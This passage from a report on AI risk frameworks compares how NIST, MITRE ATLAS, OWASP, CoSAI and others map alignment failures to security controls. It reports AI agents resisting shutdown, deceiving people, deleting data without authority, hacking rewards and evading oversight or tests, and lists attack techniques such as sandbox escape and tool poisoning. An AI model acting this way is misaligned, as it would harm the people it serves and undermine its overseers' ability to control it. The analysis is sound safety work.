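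The closest NIST came to explaining the cuts was a sentence it added to the final version, which limits the profile to risks with an existing evidence base and excludes "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. In mid-2024 this was a reasonable ground for leaving out scheming, since the researchers in the experiment had deliberately trained their model to deceive. It is a weaker ground for removing mis-specified goals, which the draft treated as an ordinary mistake by developers. While the draft was open for comment, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, submitted *Comments on NIST AI 600-1* (2024), which gave sycophancy as an example from existing models. A sycophantic model tells users what it predicts they want to hear instead of being honest.

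### A row from the Secure Controls Framework's mapping

AI 600-1 also suggests actions for managing its twelve risks. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2026) maps these actions, not the risks themselves, to the framework's catalogue of controls. If NIST added misalignment as a thirteenth risk, this crosswalk would gain no rows unless NIST also suggested new actions.

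One of the existing actions, GV-1.3-007, bears on loss of control. It advises organisations to devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a generative AI system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". The row has these parts:

- **Target control:** AAT-18.1, under which an organisation prioritises, responds to and remediates AI risks on the basis of assessments.
- **Rationale:** functional.
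- **Relation:** "intersects with".
- **Strength:** 5 out of 10.

The relation is easy to defend. The two items overlap because halting a dangerous system is one way to respond to a risk. The control also covers many other responses, such as correcting a chatbot that quotes the wrong prices. The action requires a plan for halting a system, which the control doesn't mention. As with NIST's advice on deactivation, a company could largely meet the control without such a plan.

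The rating of 5 measures only the overlap, not how serious the risk is, how much of it the control removes or whether the plan would work. A plan that assumes the agent will stop when someone presses a button would get the same 5 as a plan that also deals with copies of the agent on other machines.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better protection. GV-1.3-003 advises developers to plan, before they build highly capable models, periodic tests of whether a model might misuse CBRN information or offensive cyber capabilities. The mapper marked it as a subset of AAT-10, a general control on testing AI, with a strength of 10. Tests for dangerous capabilities are a kind of AI testing, but an organisation could run a large testing programme under AAT-10 that never includes them.

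In practice, the score mostly depends on the type of relation. In the early Govern rows of the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2026), which maps the AI RMF itself, every "equal" or "subset of" row scores 10, and every "intersects with" row scores 5 or 8. The AI 600-1 table is slightly less regular, with at least one "subset of" row that scores 5. Adding up or averaging these scores to show how well a company has covered its AI risks therefore mostly counts types of relation.

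In the same mapping of the AI RMF, control AAT-01.2 comes closer to addressing alignment than the NIST item it is mapped to. It requires organisations to design AI systems in a way that will "minimize emergent properties or unintended consequences". A misgeneralised goal is an unintended consequence of training, so the control partly covers it. The NIST item covers only building the characteristics of trustworthy AI into an organisation's policies and practices.

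### Proposals to add the missing risks

MIRI had asked NIST to expand the draft's treatment of misalignment. It proposed a separate category for mis-specified goals, deception and power-seeking, and argued that these risks need different measurements and precautions from problems such as over-reliance. It also pointed out that misalignment can arise without a person interacting with the system, which makes "human-AI configuration" a poor heading for it. NIST removed the wording on misalignment from that heading but did not create the new category.

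MIRI's comment also suggested actions under the AI RMF's functions, and most of the alignment concepts have a fairly specific one:

| Concept | Function | Action proposed by MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | None | No specific action, though the new category would have named mis-specified goals |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Map | Set up warnings for use in a new domain, where earlier assumptions may no longer hold |
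| Scheming | Measure | Run exercises in which testers treat the system as an adversary of the safety measures |
| Evaluation awareness | Measure | Test whether the system can evade or manipulate evaluations |
| Power-seeking | Measure | Regularly test whether the system can get around security and safety measures |
| Loss of control | Manage | Make sure that operators can deactivate the system despite strong incentives not to |

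Several of these actions would suit a security team. Such teams already simulate intruders, which is close to treating the system as an adversary, and a control catalogue would probably contain a control to pair with this action. MIRI's proposal under Govern would be harder to map. Before continuing, the developer of a system that could cause large-scale harm would have to make a case guaranteeing that the system would not do so. Few security controls require a guarantee, and MIRI itself stresses how little anyone understands about the inner workings of current models.

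The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has written its own profiles of the AI RMF. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) is for developers of general-purpose models. A second profile, from February 2026, is about agents. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) reports that this second profile treats model-centred approaches as inadequate for systems that make independent decisions and can generate their own sub-goals.

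The agentic profile covers risks that AI 600-1 leaves out. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) lists subversion of oversight, self-replication and collusion between agents among them. Subversion of oversight partly corresponds to loss of control, and also to scheming if the agent conceals what it is doing. Self-replication partly corresponds to both power-seeking and loss of control, because an agent that copies itself gains resources and becomes harder to stop. The six concepts don't capture collusion well, since they mostly describe a single system.

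Identifying these risks falls under Map, but much of the difficulty comes under Measure. Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk*, a vendor's blog post and so a weaker source, describes the profile's guidance on Measure for agents as detailed. It argues that the evaluations most organisations use do not reliably capture collusion or deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal. The AI RMF calls for documenting risks that cannot be measured. MIRI wanted developers to also assess whether it was safe to continue, since a risk that is hard to measure is not necessarily small.

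The Stanford critique accepts that the agentic profile identifies real risks but argues that its controls "assume away the condition they are meant to address". For example, a shutdown mechanism works on an agent that has made an honest mistake and can't change the mechanism, but an agent that subverts oversight might subvert the shutdown mechanism too. A crosswalk that paired "subversion of oversight" with "shutdown mechanism" would correctly identify the control's purpose but could still give a false impression of safety.

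### The unfinished revision

As of August 2026, NIST described its revision of the AI RMF as still in progress. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice about the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. These changes would not add any alignment risk to those the framework covers.

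Deleting categories from the AI RMF would affect existing crosswalks. Govern 3, the category on workforce diversity, is one of the few items that the Secure Controls Framework's crosswalk marks as "equal" to one of the framework's own controls. If NIST deletes Govern 3, the crosswalk will lose one of its closest matches.

NIST has also begun work on a profile for critical infrastructure and published a concept note for it in April 2026. The executive order on the term "super intelligence" has so far not changed the framework's name. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), which it last modified the day after the order, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

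In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which addresses agents that act without instruction and ties its advice to the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST evidently no longer considers such behaviour too speculative to plan for, which removes its stated reason for keeping the risk out of AI 600-1.

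## MITRE ATLAS and its mapping to security controls

MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. Its entries come from observed attacks and from realistic demonstrations by red teams, testers who play the part of attackers (MITRE, 2023). Its structure comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. MITRE researchers have mapped ATLAS to the controls in SP 800-53, so a reader can follow a threat from an attacker's goal to a specific safeguard. Alignment failures are hard to trace this way because the mapping starts with an attacker.

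### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS has four main kinds of entry:

- A tactic is something an adversary is trying to achieve, such as keeping a foothold in a system ("Persistence").
- A technique is a way of achieving it, such as poisoning the data a model learns from. Some techniques divide into narrower sub-techniques.
- A mitigation is a security concept or type of technology that can keep an attack from succeeding.
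- A case study describes a real incident or an exercise, and names the actor and the target.

In one case study, two people in China, listed in the actor field as "Two individuals", used a camera hijack to get past the facial recognition service of Shanghai's tax office, then used a shell company to fraudulently collect $77 million.

For alignment failures, the definition of a tactic matters most. In MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, all 16 tactic descriptions begin with "The adversary is", as in "The adversary is trying to gain higher-level permissions." Techniques are grouped under tactics, so an analyst recording an event has to say what an adversary wanted. An agent that gives itself administrator rights because it misread an instruction has gained higher-level permissions, but there is no adversary.

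The July file has 16 tactics and 37 mitigations. Other websites give different totals, partly because ATLAS changes often. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it has moved to monthly releases. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training organisation, lists 35 mitigations, which matches the total before MITRE added two in late July.

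EC-Council counts 57 case studies and 170 techniques, but MITRE's May file (2026) has only 101 techniques. EC-Council's technique total probably includes sub-techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for November 2025, a total of 140. Shortly before that, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques.

### Techniques that involve agents

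Much of the recent growth concerns agents. Some of the new techniques came from Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. These are among the techniques MITRE has created since October 2025:

| Technique | Created | What the adversary does |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | November 2025 | Uses an agent's access to documents, email or code to find passwords |
| AI Agent Clickbait | November 2025 | Designs a web page that lures a browsing agent into clicking on or copying something harmful |
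| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | November 2025 | Uses an agent's tools to destroy data |
| Deploy AI Agent | January 2026 | Launches an agent inside the victim's systems |
| Escape to Host | January 2026 | Breaks out of a sandbox (an isolated environment), for example by changing an agent's settings |
| AI Agent | January 2026 | Sends orders through the victim's own agent, and may tell it not to report what it does |
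| AI Agent Tool Poisoning | March 2026 | Tampers with a tool so that agents using it misbehave |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts | July 2026 | Publishes malicious datasets, models or agent tools for others to download |

An agent might delete data, leave its sandbox or omit its actions from a report without anyone directing it to, because of a goal it learned in training. ATLAS describes these actions only as things an adversary does or makes an agent do.

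In its entry for "Deploy AI Agent", MITRE notes that an attacker's agent may decide for itself how to achieve the attacker's goals, which "represents a loss of control for the adversary". The entry doesn't cover a company that can no longer stop its own agent.

ATLAS lists alignment as a mitigation called "Generative AI Model Alignment", which means training a model towards human values and goals and, for agents, keeping their actions within the assigned task. ATLAS therefore treats poor alignment as a missing defence against attackers rather than a threat in its own right. A company that starts from the list of threats would find the mitigation only by looking up an attack that it counters.

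### Whether the AI system is ever the actor

None of the techniques numbered T0098 to T0115, which include all those in the table, describes an AI system acting on its own behalf. The wording of the tactics makes such a technique almost impossible to add unless MITRE counts the AI system as an adversary.

In the first 25 ATLAS case studies, the actors are people, organisations or "Unknown". A later case study, which Zenity helped to write, is about attackers who used an OpenAI service to send hidden commands to compromised machines.

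Another case study shows how a model's own failure can be included in ATLAS. Language models sometimes invent names of software packages without an attacker causing it. This became a case study because an attacker could publish malware under an invented name for people to download. The entry lists two security companies, Vulcan Cyber and Lasso Security, as the actors.

MITRE applied a similar approach to OpenClaw, an agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how a team mapped incidents involving OpenClaw to ATLAS to find the techniques that adversaries rely on. An incident in which the agent overstepped without an adversary's involvement would have been hard to map this way.

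### From threats to controls: SAFE-AI

Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, connected ATLAS to SP 800-53 for people who secure and assess AI systems. US federal agencies generally choose controls from that catalogue under NIST's Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process for information systems that is separate from the AI RMF. SAFE-AI adds guidance to three of the steps: Prepare, Select and Assess. The method works roughly as follows:

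1. Divide the system into four elements: the environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform (the software and operating system), the AI model and the AI data.
2. Take a threat, link it to a related ATLAS technique, and describe the concern it raises for AI systems.
3. List the relevant SP 800-53 controls under each element. The same control can appear under several elements.
4. Describe the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the controls are in place.
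5. Add the chosen controls to the system's security plan, then interview the system's owners using a set of questions for each control.

The resulting table covers 40 threats, and a separate list contains the 100 controls that Kressel and colleagues consider especially relevant to AI. Each risk must be addressed in at least one of the four elements.

Data poisoning illustrates the whole chain. An attacker might add doctored photographs to a security camera's training data so that the camera later accepts anyone wearing a certain badge as staff.

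| Stage | Entry for data poisoning |
|---|---|
| Tactic | Persistence (ATLAS also lists the technique under Resource Development) |
| Technique | AML.T0020, Poison Training Data |
| Concern | Poisoned data can bias a system's decisions or plant a hidden trigger |
| Controls for the environment | SC-7, boundary protection; SC-8, transmission confidentiality and integrity |
| Controls for the platform | None |
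| Controls for the model | SC-8 |
| Controls for the data | AC-14, permitted actions without identification or authentication; CM-7, least functionality; SC-8; SI-4, system monitoring; SI-10, information input validation |
| Residual risk | The trusted data used for checking may be incomplete or unrepresentative |

SC-8 makes it harder to alter the photographs while they travel between systems, and SI-10 requires the company to check them before use. But if the doctored photographs look ordinary and came from a supplier the company trusted, the camera could still learn the badge even with both controls working properly. SAFE-AI covers suppliers in other rows, and its data poisoning row also recommends continual testing.

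The table does not show how much each control reduces a threat or use relations such as "subset of" or "intersects with". Its column for ATLAS identifiers is headed only "Related". The residual risk column partly makes up for this by showing where a set of controls is likely to fail.

SAFE-AI is also out of date. Kressel and colleagues published it in April 2025, before MITRE created any of the agent techniques in the earlier table. Some of the ATLAS entries it links to have also changed. For example, AML.T0053 was "LLM Plugin Compromise" in SAFE-AI but is now "AI Agent Tool Invocation", so a company that kept only the number would find a technique with a different name.

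### The six alignment concepts in the same chain

Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that accidental threats can have similar consequences to attacks, and they recommend addressing these threats in any threat-based defence. But their paper covers only security and excludes reliability, the NIST characteristic that best fits specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation.

Even so, two of the 40 rows are useful for mapping alignment failures because they describe problems that can arise without an attacker. "Excessive Agency" covers AI components with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. "AI bias" covers unintended causes of inaccurate results, including spurious correlations in the data.

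In the table below, a technique counts only if the failure could come under it without anyone inventing an adversary.

| Concept | ATLAS techniques | SAFE-AI | Where the chain stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | None | Partial: Excessive Agency | At least privilege, if the agent needs the access it misuses |
| Goal misgeneralisation | None | Partial: AI bias | At the controls, which don't test what the model has learned |
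| Scheming | None | None | At the tactic |
| Evaluation awareness | None | None | At the tactic |
| Power-seeking | None | Partial: Excessive Agency | At the controls, if the agent finds a way around its permissions |
| Loss of control | Partial: an attacker takes over an agent | Partial: Excessive Agency | At human approval, if the agent can bypass it |

Loss of control is the only concept with a partial counterpart among ATLAS's techniques. The term applies whatever the cause, and an attacker who hijacks an agent can be the cause. One of MITRE's newest mitigations limits an agent's retries, tool calls and spending, and includes conditions for stopping the agent safely. It would also help when there is no attacker.

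The video game from the earlier example, in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, is a case of spurious correlation. The controls under "AI bias" include assessments, a baseline configuration and records of where the data came from. Since nobody has tampered with the game, all of these could be in order and the system would still run to the right. To find the problem, someone would have to think of testing the system with the coin elsewhere. The row's ATLAS identifier doesn't help either, because it refers to an attack, "Poison Training Data", that didn't happen here.

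Evaluation awareness closely resembles the ATLAS technique "Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion", in which malware can look for monitoring tools or other signs that it is running in an analyst's test environment. A model does something similar when it notices that the customer names in a database are invented. The technique doesn't count as a counterpart because it concerns an adversary's malware, but developers could still respond to both in the same way, by making tests harder to tell from real use. This matters especially for SAFE-AI because continual testing is one of its most common recommendations, and a model that behaves better in tests would make the results misleading.

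MITRE's mitigation "AI Red Team", added in July 2026, has a related limitation. It calls for exercises in which testers simulate an adversary attacking the AI system, so a team could run them regularly without learning whether its agent would try to get around the monitoring. MIRI's comment to NIST proposed exercises in which the AI system itself is the adversary.

### A catalogue with the agent as the threat

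AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026), from a small company called AEGIS Operations LLC, attempts to fill this gap. It treats the AI agent as the source of the threat. Its 29 techniques are grouped under ten tactics, which are types of failure rather than an adversary's goals. The main example is an agent that has the technical ability to delete emails and does so without authorisation from anyone with the right to give it.

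Most of the techniques come from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks examining agents in live use and documented 11 types of failure. The company added four more after testing one of its own products.

ATX-1 has partial counterparts for four of the alignment concepts:

- Specification gaming: "False Completion Reporting" would cover an agent that deletes failing tests and then reports that the program works.
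- Scheming: the same tactic covers false reports, and another covers an agent secretly changing its own rules. However, ATX-1 assumes that the agent has no malicious intent.
- Power-seeking: "Authority Boundary Violation" covers an agent that exceeds the authority it was given.
- Loss of control: "Resource Exhaustion" includes background processes that keep running after a session ends.

It has nothing that corresponds to goal misgeneralisation or evaluation awareness. The causes it lists are mostly safeguards missing from the design of agents, such as a record of who may authorise what. It does not list what a model learned in training as a cause.

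The catalogue needs more work before anyone builds a crosswalk on it. One tactic, TA009, has two names with quite different meanings in the same document, "Provider Constraint Opacity" and "Evade Detection or Oversight". AEGIS Initiative describes the catalogue as covering harm without an external adversary, yet in one of its cases a crafted prompt falsely claims authority to send a mass email. This is prompt injection, which ATLAS already covers. The company also pairs the techniques with features of its own governance protocol, so its suggested mitigations are not independent advice.

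### Reasons to keep ATLAS limited to attackers

MITRE has good reason not to add every AI failure to ATLAS. ATLAS's tactics are useful because attackers plan. A defender who learns that a password was stolen can guess that the intruder will next look for more access, and can watch for it. A model with a misgeneralised goal may fail in one step, with no preparation for a defender to interrupt.

Many ATLAS entries carry the identifier of the matching ATT&CK entry, which helps security teams use the two together. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 182 groups and 61 campaigns in the October release of ATT&CK, and defenders can study how a particular group tends to operate. AI agents that game their tests have no obvious equivalent of a group.

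These reasons are weaker for scheming. A scheming agent would hide its aim and perhaps look for more permissions or a way around its monitoring. "Privilege Escalation" and "Defense Evasion" would describe much of that behaviour if "adversary" could mean the agent. MITRE could try this with little effort by allowing an AI system in the actor field of a case study and leaving the tactics as they are. The analyst would need evidence that the agent was working against its operators, which a log of its actions may not provide. Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation would still belong in a separate catalogue of failures, because neither requires the agent to be working against anyone.

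## OWASP's risk lists and their crosswalks

OWASP writes its risk lists for people who build software. Most entries describe a weakness in an application rather than an attacker's action, so the lists can accommodate an AI system that goes wrong by itself more easily than ATLAS can. OWASP first treated this problem as one of too much access, then as deceptive behaviour by agents, and since December 2025 as "rogue agents". It has also published crosswalks that connect the "rogue agents" category to security controls.

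### From "excessive agency" to "rogue agents"

Excessive agency, which SAFE-AI also lists as a threat, is entry LLM06 in OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on large language models (LLMs). An example is an assistant that only needs to read a calendar but can also delete appointments. The entry applies whatever causes the model to misbehave, whether an attack, an ambiguous request or a mistake. The remedy is to remove the abilities the application doesn't need, which limits the damage without changing the model's goals.

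In February 2025, OWASP added a taxonomy of threats to agents. The December update, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), numbers them T1 to T17. The closest to an alignment failure is T7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", in which agents take harmful or disallowed actions because they misinterpret their goals or use deception to achieve them. OWASP says this happens when agents develop misaligned strategies "without direct malicious input".

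A few pages later, the same document describes T7 differently, as a threat that occurs when attackers exploit prompt injection or an AI system's tendency to get around constraints. The inconsistency may arise because OWASP defines threat modelling as analysing a system from an adversarial perspective, which is hard to apply to a threat with no adversary.

None of the five examples under T7 mentions an attacker:

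- A stock-trading system gets around regulations to meet its profit targets.
- An agent manipulates its own availability targets so that nobody can shut it down.
- An agent falsely claims to have a vision impairment so that a person will solve a CAPTCHA for it.
- A military drone in a simulation treats its operator's order to abort as an obstacle, with lethal results.
- An agent trades shares using confidential information about a merger.

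The drone story is poor evidence because the US Air Force officer who told it later said it was a thought experiment. In most of the other examples, the agent breaks rules or deceives people to finish an assigned task, so T7 only partly covers scheming.

The taxonomy also includes "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems" (T13), but this category covers malicious or compromised agents that operate outside normal monitoring. Agents that go rogue by accident were harder to place. Trend Micro, a security company, pointed out in 2024 that such cases often stem from a weakness rather than from an ATLAS technique or an OWASP vulnerability. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (August 2025) proposed adding "benign goal drift" to a related OWASP guide.

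OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December, with contributions from more than 100 experts. The tenth entry, ASI10, shares its name with T13 and much of its content with T7. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, three of the project's leaders, summarize ASI10 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action".

### What ASI10 covers

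Snyk's training lesson *Rogue agents*, which closely follows the OWASP entry, defines rogue agents as "malicious or compromised AI agents" that depart from their intended function or authorised scope and act "harmfully, deceptively, or parasitically" among people or other agents. SC Media reports that each of their actions may look legitimate, so a safeguard that checks one action at a time can miss the problem.

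PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's glossary entry, gives the common forms:

- **Goal drift and scheming:** an agent appears to comply while pursuing a hidden objective.
- **Workflow hijacking:** an agent takes over a trusted workflow and redirects it.
- **Collusion and self-replication:** agents work together in unintended ways or make copies of themselves.
- **Reward hacking:** an agent games the measure it is supposed to improve.

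Aikido, another vendor, summarises two of OWASP's examples. In one, an agent reads a single poisoned instruction and keeps leaking data afterwards. In the other, an agent assigned to cut cloud costs deletes backups. The second agent is gaming its specification, since deleting backups does cut costs, and it needs no attacker.

OWASP evidently intends to include the cost-cutting agent, although the literal wording, "malicious or compromised", excludes it because the agent has no harmful intent and nobody has attacked it. Sotiropoulos's January slides, *Agentic Security* (2026), use "misaligned or compromised" instead and list behavioural drift as a cause, alongside repeated injections and compromised components.

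The example in the slides involves no attacker either. An agent on the coding platform Replit invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database, then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion.

It is less clear that this agent was scheming. It may have hidden the deletion, or it may have made up a plausible answer, as it had made up the task. Sotiropoulos cautions that "deceptive" behaviours are "not a Terminator Movie" and cites OpenAI research that links hallucination to an emphasis on supplying answers.

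Snyk uses an older case that involved no AI agent. In 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital left one server running code from 2003, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Every trade was valid and authorised. The case shows how a system can depart from its purpose without exceeding its permissions, but it reveals little about learned goals, because programmers had explicitly written the old code's behaviour.

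OWASP has reason to keep attackers prominent in the entry. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a 2026 OWASP report that documents incidents in nearly every category of agentic risk. According to Cybersecurity News' *OWASP Releases AI Security Report to Empower Security Professionals with New Tools* (2026), OWASP argues in the same report that safety and security cannot be separate disciplines once a system has autonomy and access to tools.

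### Behaviour after the divergence

ASI10 covers what an agent does once it has departed from its purpose. Prompt injection, goal hijacking and tampering with a supplier's components can all cause this, and OWASP lists them separately. The division is practical because a company may have to contain an agent before anyone knows why it is misbehaving.

However, the word "drift" implies that the agent behaved properly to begin with. A system with a misgeneralised goal already had the wrong goal when training ended, but no situation had yet revealed it. In the video game with the coin, a monitor would record running to the right as normal behaviour, so it would detect no change after the designers moved the coin.

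OWASP compares rogue agents to insider threats, and most of the suggested controls are ones that a security team would recognise:

| Control | What it does | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Least agency | Gives an agent only the autonomy its task needs | Access |
| Trust zones | Keep an agent from affecting unrelated work | Access |
| Watchdog agents | Look for unusual patterns in other agents' behaviour | Behaviour |
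| Agent manifest | Declares an agent's expected inputs, tool use and outputs, and blocks anything else | Behaviour |
| Kill switch and credential revocation | Stop an agent or cut off its access | Access |
| Gated reintegration | Requires new checks and human approval before an agent returns to work | Depends on the checks |

The manifest comes closest to the agent's goal. Snyk distinguishes permissions, which determine what an agent *can* do, from manifests, which determine what it *should* do. A manifest for the coding agent that renames functions can allow it to edit tests but not delete them. The manifest would probably still allow code that recognises the test inputs, because code is one of the agent's expected outputs.

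Manifests check behaviour against a description of the task, so whoever writes the description has to anticipate how an agent might defeat the task's purpose. Snyk acknowledges that such manifests are still an emerging practice and that most teams have never written down a system's intent. It also warns that watchdog agents can drift in the same way, because they are agents too.

Even so, OWASP's coverage of the alignment concepts has improved considerably:

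| Concept | Excessive agency (LLM06) | Misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7) | Rogue agents (ASI10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Partial: limits the damage | Partial: meeting a profit target by breaking rules | Direct: reward hacking |
| Goal misgeneralisation | None | Partial: misinterpreted goals | Partial: goal drift, if behaviour changes |
| Scheming | None | Partial: deception to complete a task | Direct: apparent compliance with a hidden objective |
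| Evaluation awareness | None | None | None |
| Power-seeking | Partial: removes permissions the task doesn't need | Partial: an agent resists shutdown | Partial: self-replication |
| Loss of control | Partial: limits autonomy | Partial: an agent resists shutdown | Partial: containing an agent that has diverged |

The two direct counterparts are specific forms listed under ASI10, "Rogue Agents". A crosswalk that maps only the heading omits these forms, so it can't show when a control helps against self-replication but does nothing about reward hacking.

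People who use the list also interpret ASI10 differently. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a review of security frameworks, summarises it as "rogue agent misalignment" and finds OWASP's coverage strongest in other areas, such as memory poisoning and the tool supply chain. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) assigns OWASP's agentic codes to 451 incidents, 350 of which have more than one code. Its rule for ASI10 includes agents that an adversary operates. A criminal's agent that carries out a fraud exactly as its operator wants could therefore receive the code, so the number of ASI10 incidents in the registry is not a count of alignment failures.

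### OWASP's crosswalk of September 2026

A list of ten risks on its own gives a security team little to implement. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents a rival framework, criticises the OWASP lists as difficult to turn into controls.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September, addresses this problem by connecting 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks. The crosswalk has grown quickly since April, when *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, by project leader Guilherme Junior, described 41 vulnerabilities from three lists: ten for LLM applications, ten for agents and 21 for data security. It covered 20 frameworks then, and 21 when OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* described it in June.

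Every mapping file lists the controls from one framework that "address" a given vulnerability. "Address" is looser than the relations in NIST's IR 8477. A control might address a rogue agent by preventing the behaviour, limiting the damage, or requiring someone to write a policy about it.

The files for the agentic list cover ASI10 along with the other nine risks. Guilherme Junior describes the emphasis of each file, and for four of the frameworks it is as follows:

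| Framework | Emphasis of the agentic mapping | What it could contribute against a rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Chains of attack techniques | An account of the attack, if there was one |
| AI RMF | Autonomy policy, based on item GV-1.7 | A way to retire the agent safely |
| CSF 2.0 | Autonomy policy, starting from the Govern function | Decisions about how much the agent may do |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An impact assessment under A.5.2 for each risk | An estimate of the harm to people |

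None of these emphases concerns what the agent is trying to achieve, and only the autonomy policies have much to do with its access.

The ATLAS mapping suits an agent that an attacker has hijacked, because a chain of techniques can show how the attacker got in and what they made the agent do. But ASI10 does not cover the initial intrusion, which falls under other entries.

GV-1.7 is a strange basis for a policy on autonomy because it is NIST's item on decommissioning AI systems safely. It is useful when a company has to withdraw a rogue agent, but a company could follow it carefully without restricting what its agents do while they are in use. The Govern function in CSF 2.0 is a more natural place for the policy because it covers roles, responsibilities and oversight, though the company would still have to decide what the policy should contain.

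ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, calls in A.5.2 for a process to assess an AI system's effects on people and society. An assessor might foresee that a cost-cutting agent could delete backups, but as with NIST's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005, the process works only if someone thinks of that failure.

Some of the other mappings offer more concrete help. The file for the CIS Controls, a catalogue of security safeguards, treats agents' credentials as privileged access. The file for ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, includes the design of a kill switch. The EU AI Act file connects each agentic risk to the article on human oversight.

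A company could use these mappings to remove the cost-cutting agent's permission to delete backups, require a person's approval for deletions, or stop the agent once somebody noticed the problem. These precautions are sensible, but the agent would still have a reason to look for other harmful ways to save money, such as turning off security logs. The more direct fix is to change the agent's performance measure so that it penalizes lost data, which is a decision about the agent's objective rather than a security control.

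### The AIUC-1 crosswalk

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), a crosswalk published in May, maps the standard's requirements to the risks in the Agentic Top 10. A company can use it to look up the risks related to a requirement, or the requirements related to a risk such as ASI10.

OWASP also looked for what was missing. It identified eight priority areas in which AIUC-1 may need new or expanded requirements, and highlighted five themes:

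- **Agent identity:** knowing which agent took an action and under whose authority.
- **Runtime containment:** restricting what an agent can do while it is running.
- **Architectural monitoring:** watching how the parts of a system interact.
- **Supply chain attestation:** evidence that components are genuine and unaltered.
- **Schema controls:** checks that data and instructions to tools have the expected structure.

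Runtime containment probably matters most for ASI10 because it can work regardless of the agent's goal. Agent identity would help investigators afterwards. Schema controls would do little about the cost-cutting agent because its command to delete the backups could be correctly formatted.

None of the five themes covers how to find out what goal an agent has learned, but AIUC-1 may still not address this. OWASP compared the standard with its own list, so its analysis could reveal only gaps relative to that list. For instance, ASI10 has no counterpart to evaluation awareness, so the comparison would not prompt OWASP to look for it in AIUC-1.

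### "Rogue Actions" in the CoSAI Risk Map

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has a category called "Rogue Actions" in its Risk Map. The name is very similar to OWASP's "Rogue Agents", but it refers to events rather than actors.

*Sapien* (2026), a paper about software that enforces policies on agents, also uses the term "rogue actions" for inappropriate tool calls that diverge from the user's intent. These calls can result from an attack or arise "spontaneously during benign operation". In one example, a browsing agent got a "not found" message during a search, so it collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. If the agent then went back to its normal work, few people would call the agent itself rogue. "Intersects with" therefore best describes the relation between the two categories.

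In November 2025, CoSAI (2025) published mappings for 15 risks and eight controls. They connect Rogue Actions to other frameworks as follows:

| Framework | Entry for Rogue Actions |
|---|---|
| STRIDE | Tampering; elevation of privilege |
| OWASP's LLM list | LLM06, excessive agency |
| ATLAS | None among the key mappings |
| AI RMF | None, since CoSAI mostly mapped controls to it rather than risks |

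STRIDE is Microsoft's set of six threat categories for software. CoSAI describes two of these categories, tampering as unauthorised modification of data, models or outputs, and elevation of privilege as gaining more access than intended. Neither describes the unsolicited emails well, because the browsing agent altered nothing and may have used only the access it already had.

Excessive agency is a better but still partial match. CoSAI finished its mappings on 5 November 2025, about five weeks before OWASP published the Agentic Top 10, so the mappings could not include ASI10.

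Another field in the Risk Map records the kind of access an attacker would need. For Rogue Actions, the options include "agent", meaning an AI agent that can use tools. This brings CoSAI closer than ATLAS to allowing for the AI system to be the actor, but the field's definition still assumes an attacker.

CoSAI warns that its mappings are neither authoritative nor endorsed by the other frameworks' maintainers. It finds STRIDE too coarse for problems specific to AI, and the AI RMF not detailed enough for specific technical controls. It also names four risks without a direct ATLAS technique, including excessive data handling, which it says concern policy and compliance rather than attacks.

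Rogue Actions is not one of those four examples. CoSAI notes that an empty field can mean either uncertainty or the lack of a clear match. An entry like SSSOM's "NoTermFound" would remove this ambiguity.

### What a filled cell proves

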